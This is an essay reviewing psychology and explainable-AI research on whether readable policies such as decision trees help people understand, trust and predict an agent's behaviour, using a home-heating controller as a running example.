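Some philosophers doubt that every explanation involves a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that curious people often ask about a fact with no foil in mind, and that a good answer to them is an unbroken chain of causes. Temple argued that "why $P$ rather than $Q$?" only means "why $P$ and not $Q$?", which is an ordinary question about a single combined fact. Peter Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would require a full explanation of $P$ and another of why $Q$ didn't happen, which is more than the person wanted. Ruben thinks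 older theories of explanation can already deal with contrasts, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) report in *Explaining Explanations in AI*.

Some experimental evidence also counts against a purely contrastive account. In *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* (2019), people who compared two cases preferred explanations that named all the factors needed to produce the effect over those that named only the factor that differed. They would presumably want to hear both that the room was cold on Tuesday and that somebody was due home. A path through a decision tree lists conditions that together are enough to produce the action, so the result, if it holds up, favors showing people the whole path.

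### Choosing among causes

Even a short story contains more causes than people want in an explanation. In a story by Kahneman and Tversky, Mr. Jones dies when a truck hits his car on his way home from work. The psychologist Hilton later counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in it. In one version Mr. Jones takes an unusual route to enjoy the view, and in another he takes his normal route but leaves early. Participants imagined being his family and completed a sentence that began "if only". They tended to wish that the unusual event in their version had not happened.

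Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people explain events by citing abnormal conditions. The space shuttle *Challenger* could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the atmosphere, but oxygen is there at every launch. Faulty seals are not, so they make the better explanation. Hesslow had a similar idea and stated it exactly. Let $a$ be the case to explain, $E$ the property it has, and $R$ a set of ordinary cases that lack this property. A cause $C$ is an adequate explanation if:

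1. for every case $x$ in $R$, $x$ would have had property $E$ if $C$ had been true of it; and
2. $a$ would not have had property $E$ if $C$ had not been true of it.

Suppose the heating normally comes on at seven in the morning, but one cold Thursday it stays off because the family is away. The family's absence passes both parts of the test. If they had been away on the other mornings, the heating would have stayed off then too, and if they had been at home on Thursday, it would have come on. The rule that the heating runs only when someone is at home or due back fails the first part, because it was also in force on the other mornings, when the heating came on. By this test, the policy is like the oxygen, because it is always there.

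A printed decision tree does not show which readings are unusual, so an explainer also needs a log of past states to identify them.

Besides abnormality, people consider whether someone caused the event and whether they meant to. In another experiment by Hilton and colleagues, ice on a road caused an accident. Participants rated the explanation highest if somebody had deliberately sprayed the road with water, lower if somebody had spilled the water by accident, and lowest if the water came from a storm. Similarly, a householder whose heating stayed off because the calendar was empty might be more interested in the teenager who deleted the entries than in the empty calendar.

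### Causes and statistics

Suppose a bag contains only red balls and somebody takes one out. If you ask why that ball is red, it helps to hear that someone painted it, but not that all the balls in the bag are red. But if you ask why the person drew a red ball, the contents of the bag are a good explanation, because the person couldn't have drawn any other color. Miller takes this example from Josephson and Josephson and adds one about a student who got 50 percent on an exam. The student will not be satisfied to learn that most of the class scored about the same.

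A log might show that the heating comes on at four on 95 percent of winter weekdays, which gives the householder good reason to expect it at four tomorrow. But the log doesn't explain why the heating came on today, since the family's return at five is the reason for both the pattern and today's case. The trees that Mern and colleagues designed have the same limitation. They give probabilities for the agent's next moves, which an analyst can use to plan ahead, but they don't explain any of the moves.

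Miller supports this finding mostly with examples. The experiments in the same part of the review mostly address a different question, whether people judge an explanation by how likely it is to be true. Miller's claim that probabilities "probably don't matter" also goes too far, because people respond to probabilities when they can see them clearly.

### Explanation as conversation

Hilton argued that explaining is something one person does for another, and that it follows the ordinary rules of conversation. The philosopher Grice had sorted these rules into four groups: speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear.

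Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people follow these rules when they explain. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Some participants believed the listener already knew about George's character, and others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants mentioned the causes they thought the listener didn't know.

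This complicates the comparison between the policy and the oxygen, because sometimes the policy is the information the listener lacks. A mother who knows how the heating works needs to hear that her son is coming home early. If a guest already knows that the son is on his way but thinks the heating runs on a timer, the explanation should give the rule the heating follows, which is the policy.

Too much information can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study when participants learned that the details had been chosen at random. Apparently people had assumed that nobody would mention the details unless they mattered. Operators who receive a complete tree may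 make the same assumption about tests that had no bearing on the action they asked about. Predicting grades is very different from reading a tree, though, and highlighting the relevant path might prevent the problem.

### Reasons and goals

In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers described the shapes as if they were people, with intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller concludes that users will expect machines to explain themselves as people do.

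The psychologist Malle developed a detailed theory of how people explain each other's behavior. They look for an ordinary cause when the behavior is unintentional, such as a fall. They usually explain intentional behavior by giving the person's reasons, which consist of what the person wanted and believed. They may also mention the background to those reasons, such as the person's character or culture, or the conditions that made success possible. The theory can be right about these explanations even if beliefs and desires are a poor account of what goes on in the brain.

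A reason for the heating would be that it is on to warm the room by five, because the calendar shows that somebody will be home then. It matters that this explanation mentions the calendar. In an example from Malle and colleagues, a woman goes back indoors for her key. A speaker who explains this by saying that the key is in there seems to share her belief, while one who says that she *thinks* it is leaves open whether she is right. A tree with a test labeled "somebody is due home" likewise presents the calendar entry as a fact. If the calendar is out of date, the label is false, and only an explanation that mentions the calendar will help the householder find the mistake.

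People generally prefer explanations of successful actions that give the goal. Leddo and colleagues found that participants thought "Fred was hungry" a more likely explanation for Fred's trip to a restaurant than "Fred had money in his pocket". The conditions for an action matter more when it fails, so it makes sense to say that Fred had no coffee because he couldn't pay for it. In 2010 Broekens and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation for software agents' actions. People preferred to hear the goal when a single action was enough to achieve it. For an action in a longer sequence, they also valued hearing what the agent would do next.

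### What makes an explanation seem good

The philosopher Thagard proposed that people accept an explanation if it is coherent, meaning it fits what they already believe. Other things being equal, they should also prefer explanations that cite fewer causes (simplicity) and account for more facts (breadth).

In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall tested whether people prefer simpler explanations, using a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms. Or she might have stopped exercising and caught both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. Participants preferred pregnancy, but they may have chosen it because it was more probable, not because it was simpler. If each of the four conditions independently affects one woman in 20, the chance of having the other three together is one in 8,000, so pregnancy is 400 times more likely.

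Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, used invented diseases to separate the effects of simplicity and probability. Students acted as doctors to an alien called Treda, who had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose Tritchet's syndrome as the most satisfying explanation.

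In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, with different numbers for different groups. In one group, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 250 and 220 had the other two diseases. If those two diseases are independent, about 73 aliens should have both (250 × 220 ÷ 750), which makes the combination about one and a half times as likely as the single disease. Yet 61 percent of this group chose the single disease. In the group where the combination was ten times as likely, 39 percent still did.

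Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices of all eight groups. If $p$ is the proportion who choose the single disease, and $R$ is its probability divided by that of the combination, the curve is approximately

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.31 + 0.80 \ln R$$

If the students' choices had matched the probabilities, the 1.31 would have been 0 and the 0.80 would have been 1. The 0.80 was not significantly different from 1, so the students as a group responded to the probabilities about as much as they should have. But the 1.31 means that they began with a bias toward the single disease, as if it were about four times as likely as it was ($e^{1.31} \approx 3.7$).

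This bias also seemed to affect memory. In a third experiment, students watched a series of aliens test positive or negative instead of reading the totals. In the group where the combination was twice as likely as the single disease, students who still chose the single disease later guessed that 19 percent of aliens had it. Those who chose the combination guessed 8 percent. The correct figure was about 7 percent.

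The preference for simplicity mostly disappeared when Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both diseases. Only 17 percent then chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent when they had to work out the number themselves. People seem to rely on simplicity when they lack clear information about what is likely.

Outside the laboratory, people often prefer explanations with more causes. When Zemla and colleagues (2017) used real questions, such as why China's population wasn't shrinking after 35 years of a one-child policy, participants preferred answers that combined several reasons. The preference also appeared in a controlled experiment that compared one causal mechanism with two, according to the Psychonomic Society's commentary on the research, *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*.

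The results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish causes that explain the whole outcome from causes that explain only part of it. Tritchet's syndrome is enough to explain Treda's symptoms, so the other diseases are unnecessary. But exemptions for rural families and longer lives can each account for part of China's population. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, supports this reading. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one or two causes had to explain two separate effects, and weaker when two causes worked together to produce a single effect. In a third arrangement, people preferred the more complex explanation.

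*Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) proposes that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. In one study, 286 people read about events such as a university's successful year, described with either one detail or three. On a nine-point scale, they expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 4.95 for the short descriptions and 5.59 for the long ones. In a later study with 523 people, more complex explanations were more satisfying for both kinds of event. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.24 for the simple events and 0.52 for the complex ones. But all of these explanations contained only one or two causes, and the complex ones described the causes in more depth, so the study shows a preference for detail more than for additional causes.

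### From explanations to policies

Miller and colleagues suggest that simpler explanations may build trust better, because people are more likely to understand and accept them. An explanation can be persuasive without being accurate, which is one problem with inferring that people will also understand and trust a simpler policy. Miller even writes in a review that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the goal is to get people to act in some positive way. Jacovi and Miller would call the resulting trust unwarranted, because it does not come from what the system can do.

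Miller argues that displaying the causes of a decision is not the same as explaining it, and that even a decision tree might need a separate model to explain its decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly call simplified models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. They are mainly concerned with models that approximate a black box. They compare these to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and so misleads people who don't know its limits. A tree that is itself the policy avoids this problem because it describes the policy exactly, but the reader still has to work out an explanation from it.

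To find out why an agent took one action rather than another (the foil), the reader has to trace the path to the action it took, find the paths to the foil and decide which difference between them matters. This takes a few seconds with the heating tree, and Miller and colleagues accept that some models may be simple enough to show in full. It is much harder with a lunar lander tree that has 32 end points, several of which may lead to the foil.

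A program can do some of this work. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a method by Wachter and colleagues that looks for the smallest change to the readings that would produce the foil:

$$\arg\min_{c}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(c)-T)^2 + d(c,x)$$

Here $x$ is the actual readings, $c$ is the altered readings, $f(c)$ is the output $c$ would produce, $T$ is the output the person expected, and $d$ measures how far $c$ is from $x$. The first term penalizes any $c$ that fails to produce $T$, and the second favors small changes. On Tuesday, the heating would have been off if the room had been two degrees warmer or if nobody had been due home. Which change is smaller depends on how many degrees the designer treats as equal to one person's absence. The policy doesn't specify that number, and the right number may vary with the person asking.

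An experiment described in Miller's review somewhat supports showing people more of the model. In 2013 Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a song recommender explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. Users understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, though these took more effort to read. Completeness improved understanding more than accuracy did, and users liked accurate but incomplete explanations least. However, complete explanations that were partly wrong reduced trust even though they improved understanding.

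Lombrozo measured simplicity by counting the causes in an explanation, while engineers usually count the nodes in a tree. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* mentions several other definitions, some based on a model's number of parameters. A policy can be simple by one measure and complex by another. An enormous tree may have only ten conditions behind any one action. A linear policy for *Seaquest* would need one formula for each action, but all 180 readings could affect every decision.

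Lombrozo's students were also trying to identify a hidden cause, whereas someone who reads the tree that controls the heating can see the cause directly. The experiments are more relevant to surrogates, where several trees may fit a network's behavior. The preference for simplicity is a danger there, because people may find the smaller tree more convincing even if the larger one has higher fidelity. Since this preference weakened when students saw the relevant probability, printing each tree's fidelity next to it might help.

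Breadth and coherence are easier to apply to policies. A few rules that cover every state are broad in Thagard's sense, and engineers will more readily accept a decision tree that fits what they know about the machine. But they may also reject a good policy because it contradicts a mistaken belief. Most of these experiments measured which explanations people liked or believed. That is a poor guide to what they understood, because people often overrate their understanding.

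The tree that Marton and colleagues trained for the underpowered car makes it accelerate left whenever it is moving left. If you ask why the car is driving away from its destination, the explanation you can read from the tree is that the car's velocity is negative. Most people would rather hear that the car is backing up to get a run at the hill, but the tree doesn't include that purpose.

People will supply a purpose of their own, as they did for the triangles, and they may get it wrong. Anyone watching Marton and colleagues' wall-following agent in its training grid would have assumed it was heading for the goal, so a description of its behavior that didn't mention a purpose was useful.

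Designers can often use the training reward to explain an action's purpose. In the heating example, the reward weighs the cost of gas against the family's discomfort. The householder can therefore learn that the heating is on to warm the room by five, and can object if that isn't worth the gas.

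## Why people think they understand more than they do

A householder may find the two-test heating tree clear, and say they understand and trust it, without noticing that it could let the pipes freeze while the family is away. So a readable policy can make people trust it more, and even feel that they understand it, without helping them predict what the agent will do.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

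In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion and memory, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
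2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items worked.
4. They tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain than before. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts.

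People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, this pattern distinguishes the illusion from general overconfidence, which would affect all kinds of knowledge.

A decision tree is a procedure, like a recipe, so people may judge fairly well whether they can follow one. They may be worse at judging whether they know why the policy works, because that is a question about causes. Someone who reads the three MountainCar formulas may be able to calculate the next push, as they believe, but be mistaken in thinking they know how the car gets up the hill. This extrapolates from findings about zippers and pasta, but it suggests asking people about the two kinds of understanding separately.

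The wording of the question matters too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. "How does this work?" can refer to either. Someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to connect a phone, not learn about radio waves. Likewise, someone who agrees that "I understand how the heating works" may be thinking of the thermostat buttons.

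*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that people may also believe they know whatever they can easily look up. This would do little harm to an operator who always has the tree on the screen, but it would matter more in an emergency that left no time to consult it.

### Reasons with nothing in them

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people respond to the content of a reason or just to being given one. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine. Langer and colleagues called this empty reason "placebic".

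The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| Favor | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with an empty reason | Agreed with a real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favors, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small requests out of habit and pay attention to the reason when agreeing takes some effort.

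The evidence for this is thin. The gap of 33 points for small favors is a difference of five people, since 14 of 15 agreed when given the empty reason and 9 of 15 when given none. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman estimates that the empty reason helped 33 points more with small favors than with large ones, but with a standard error of 19, which makes the estimate too uncertain to rely on. Gelman also notes that when the two sizes of favor are combined, 37.5 percent of people agreed without a reason, 50 percent with the empty one and 62.5 percent with the real one, so even at face value the empty reason had only half the effect of the real one.

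Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran further experiments at copying machines and did not replicate the result. People agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Because Folkes used different conditions and wording, this is a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular version of the study, in which people accept any reason.

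*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group received no explanations. Another received real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain the recommendation was. The third received empty ones, such as the statement that the app needed the details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

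| Number of people out of 10 who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The second row shows people reporting that they understood an algorithm they had learned almost nothing about. However, the groups were too small for statistical tests, and all the participants had a background in information technology. One of the supposedly empty explanations also told users that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

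Two other experiments suggest that bad explanations don't always increase trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers of very different accuracy and found that adding an explanation never raised the trust people reported, and lowered it for the best classifier. The results may differ from those for the nutrition app because these participants could compare the explanations with cases they could judge for themselves, whereas the app's users couldn't check its arithmetic.

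A larger and more recent experiment measured both satisfaction and learning. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to decide at what age imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security pensions. The best age depends on things like marital status and lifespan, in ways few people know. Participants practiced on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. A third also received useful explanations from an "AI agent", a third received empty ones and a third received none. They then worked through ten new cases without help, for a bonus based on accuracy.

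People given useful explanations made smaller errors on the new cases than those given empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. The empty explanations were no better than none. Yet participants rated the useful and empty explanations equally satisfying. The researchers wrote the useful explanations to teach the task, so the experiment concerns knowledge of pensions more than knowledge of an agent. But it shows that explanations can receive equal satisfaction ratings even when a short test reveals a difference in learning.

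### Explanations that sound technical

An explanation can also seem better than it is because it contains scientific language. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* describes a 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. Good explanations gave a mechanism, and bad ones restated the result in other words. Half of each kind also included a statement about the brain that added nothing. The first experiment tested 81 people without training in neuroscience. The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that the irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying and had no effect on the good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience course showed the same effect.

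Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 385 students. In their first experiment, students rated both good and bad explanations more highly when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and adding pictures of brain scans made no further difference.

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, investigated why jargon makes explanations more satisfying, in nine experiments with 6,698 people. One example was about candy that gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points, from an average of 2.81. When jargon replaced ordinary words, people were also more satisfied than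 with the plain version, even though they found the explanation harder to understand.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. They found that jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and that invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect. But adding jargon to complete explanations left satisfaction unchanged, and replacing ordinary words with jargon reduced it.

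Readable policies can contain gaps of this kind. If the heating tree's second test were "thermal demand index above 0.4", and another program calculated the index, a householder could follow the tree perfectly but might assume that the index allows for frost, the age of the boiler and anything else an engineer would think of. The plain test "room below 19 degrees" gives no such impression.

### Fluent and long explanations from language models

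Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how much confidence such explanations inspire. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The researchers deliberately included questions that were difficult for the models, which answered between 50 and 63 percent of the full set correctly.

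To compare confidence with accuracy, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of estimates in band $m$, $N$ is the total number of estimates, $\text{conf}$ is the average confidence in the band and $\text{acc}$ is the share of its answers that were right. If people give ten answers a 90 percent chance of being right and six are, the gap in that band is 30 points. For GPT-3.5, the average gap was about 29 points. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap came mainly from overconfidence. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated than the rest.

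Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the right one about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time.

Everyone in this first experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show that the explanations caused the overconfidence. A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Bare answers gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. Short explanations had 24 to 34 words, and long ones had 64 to 115. People were more confident in short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with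 bare answers.

When a response began with "I am not sure", people were less confident in it. Steyvers and colleagues estimated from their data that matching this wording to the model's internal probability would bring people's confidence much closer to the model's accuracy. But people's own answers to the questions would not have improved, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

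In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates eight hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1. This is a newer kind of model that writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people. The table gives the results, including the share of wrong answers that participants accepted, which is calculated from the paper's reported accuracy.

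| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point difference between the one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. The results aren't reassuring either, because people who saw a full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

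Participants also rated the traces and summaries least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. A trace can apparently make people more willing to accept an answer without making them feel they understand the model.

These results apply most directly to programs that describe a policy in sentences. A small decision tree is neither long nor fluent, but an engineer could easily ask a language model to write a few confident paragraphs about it.

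### Predicting before rating

Someone who favors readable policies can reply that researchers know how to detect the illusion and reduce it. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure does both, because trying to explain something exposes what people don't know and lowers their ratings of their own understanding. Shymanski and colleagues report that Chromik and colleagues found a similar drop for AI systems in 2021. People who saw explanations of individual decisions thought they understood the model, especially if they weren't experts in the subject, but they rated their understanding lower after taking a test on it.

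Cruz and Lombrozo had 512 people read circular explanations, rate them and then try to explain the same phenomena themselves. Jargon raised satisfaction with the explanations by about 1.1 points before this attempt and by about half as much afterwards. Answering a follow-up question also reduced the effect, but neither exercise eliminated it.

When people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, the new rating is not necessarily more accurate. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things, so some of the drop may be general modesty. A householder who has just failed to explain a zipper might become less sure about a heating tree that they understand well.

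Predictions avoid this problem because each question has one right answer when a policy always takes the same action in the same state. A researcher could ask the householder what the heating will do at four o'clock if the room is at 17 degrees and nobody is due home, or during a frost while the family is away. The householder would rate their understanding only after answering, and the researcher could compare that rating with their score.

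Without such a test, a rise in ratings is hard to interpret. If people who see the heating tree report more trust than people who see nothing, they may have understood the policy, or they may just have liked getting an explanation. Eiband and colleagues suggest adding a group that receives an empty explanation, which for the heating could be an on-screen message such as "The controller turns the heating on when conditions require it." If the tree raises trust no more than this message does, we have no evidence that the tree's content affected trust. People may still have learned from the tree, as they did from the useful pension explanations, but we could only find that out by testing their predictions.

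## Whether people can predict what a readable policy will do

The argument's first step is that a readable form lets people understand the policy. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues (2020) objected that Roth and colleagues had presented tree policies as more interpretable than black boxes without any experiments on people, leaving it unclear how far this was true. They made a similar complaint about a method that summarizes a policy as a graph. Its inventors had shown by computer that the graph stayed fairly small as the task grew, but not that anyone could use it. A third team asked people only whether they felt they understood the agent, and people tend to overrate their understanding.

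Asking people to predict what the agent will do avoids this problem, but some predictions are much harder than others. A householder who is told that the room is at 17 degrees and nobody is due home only has to follow the heating tree to its end. A householder who looks around a cold house and tries to predict whether the heating will come on before dinner has a harder task, because they have to find the readings and foresee how they will change.

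### Tracing a policy by hand

Silva and colleagues tested the easier skill in 2020, as part of their work on training trees by gradient descent. They gave 15 people three policies for cart pole: a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five given states. They also rated how interpretable the policy was and how usable it would be as a decision aid, and the researchers timed them.

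The tree and the list were policies the researchers had trained, but the network was a simplified sample. They had reduced its weights to two values and removed the curved functions to make the arithmetic easier and less frustrating. Participants still took longer over the network and gave it lower ratings. The order of the policies by speed hardly varied from person to person. The researchers' statistic for comparing the times was 26, and it would have been 30 if the order had been the same for all 15 people. After the test, participants saw the full network and consistently said they would have given up if given that one.

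This is good evidence that people can work through a small tree faster than even a simplified network. It gives some support to Ringer and Tokic's claim that studies have found trees more interpretable, though the works they cite do not. But Silva and colleagues compared times and ratings, not the number of correct answers, so a participant who rushed through the tree and took a wrong branch would have counted as efficient.

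The easiest policy to trace may also perform worse. The rule list had the clearest speed advantage over the network, but it averaged 414 points at cart pole, compared with 499.5 for the tree.

The experiment did not measure trust or the quality of anyone's decisions. Silva and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that firefighters need to be able to trust the drones that track a wildfire, and that an agent that can give them its policy is therefore highly desirable. Participants rated the policies as aids but did not have to decide whether to follow one.

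Few operators would calculate a black-box network's output by hand. They form expectations by watching what it does. To find out what a readable policy adds, researchers therefore need to compare people who have read the policy with people who have only watched the agent.

### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) came closer to this comparison in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They asked 231 people, recruited online, to predict how a simulated car would behave on a three-lane highway. They chose driving because most people already have an idea of how a car should behave, and the explanation has to replace it with an understanding of how this particular car does behave.

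The car's policy was a complete decision tree three tests deep, which means seven tests and eight possible endings. It came from a collection of 200 driving policies that people had specified for an earlier study, and it was as large as any in that collection. Each participant saw it in one of four formats:

- a drawing of the tree;
- a paragraph that a program had generated from the tree with a template;
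- a simplified version of that text, with easier wording and indentation;
- a short program made of if-else statements.

All four formats contained the same information and described the policy exactly, so the experiment tested only presentation. Differences between a surrogate and the original policy could not affect the results.

The procedure had four stages:

1. Participants watched a one-minute video of the car. In one version it reached a finish line, and in the other it crashed into another car. The same policy drove the car in both.
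2. They watched four clips of eight seconds each. After each clip, they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated their confidence.
3. They received the policy in one of the four formats and repeated the prediction tasks.
4. They filled in a survey about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use the agent, and trust.

These questions required more work than the ones about cart pole. Participants had to judge from a moving scene which of the tree's tests were true. They also had to predict a sequence of actions, so they may have had to go through the tree again as the traffic changed.

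### The confidence-weighted score

Tambwekar and Gombolay counted correct predictions, and they also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

The letters $a$ and $b$ stand for after and before the participant saw the policy. For question $i$, $\delta$ is +1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong, and $c$ is the confidence rating, from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident". An invented participant might answer like this:

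| Question | Before seeing the policy | Points | After seeing the policy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, moderately confident | 0.6 | Right, very confident | 0.8 |
| 2 | Wrong, very confident | −0.8 | Right, moderately confident | 0.6 |
| 3 | Wrong, slightly confident | −0.4 | Wrong, not confident | −0.2 |
| 4 | Right, slightly confident | 0.4 | Right, extremely confident | 1.0 |
| Total | | −0.2 | | 2.2 |

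The participant's score is 2.2 − (−0.2), or 2.4, on a scale from −8 to 8. It comes partly from question 2, where the policy corrected a confident mistake, and partly from question 3, where the participant is still wrong but less sure than before.

A person can also raise their score without predicting any better. Suppose somebody gets the same two questions right both times, and their confidence in those answers rises from 0.4 to 1 while their confidence in the wrong ones stays at 0.4. Their score is 1.2, although they can't predict anything about the car that they couldn't before. The number of correct answers is therefore the safer measure of understanding.

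### What the drawing did for predictions

People who saw the drawing of the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people who saw the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those who saw the template text. These differences are adjusted for how well each person had done beforehand. Given the standard errors, the first difference is somewhere between half a question and two questions, and the second is in a similar range. Compared with people who saw the simplified text, confidence-weighted scores were 2.5 points higher for those who saw the tree and 1.4 points higher for those who saw the program.

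These are large differences between versions of the same seven tests. One likely reason is that a drawing lets the reader ignore most of the policy. After the first test, half of the tree no longer matters, and the reader can see which half. In a paragraph, the reader has to keep track of which sentences still apply. The format would hardly matter for the two-test heating policy, since "off if nobody is home or due, otherwise on below 19 degrees" is as easy to follow as any diagram, but it matters more when a policy has eight endings.

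We can't tell from the experiment how much the tree added to watching the car, because everyone who answered the questions a second time had received some version of the policy. A control group that repeated the questions without the policy would have shown how much people improve just by seeing the clips again. Practice should have helped all four groups about equally, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between formats.

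Tambwekar and Gombolay report an exception: people with little computer science experience did relatively better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. This probably means that the tree's lead was much smaller among beginners, not that the tree was worse for them. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, so the tree could hardly have come out ahead overall if it had done worse with everybody else. If its lead was smaller among beginners, an ordinary householder would gain less from a tree than the average result suggests, and an engineer would gain more.

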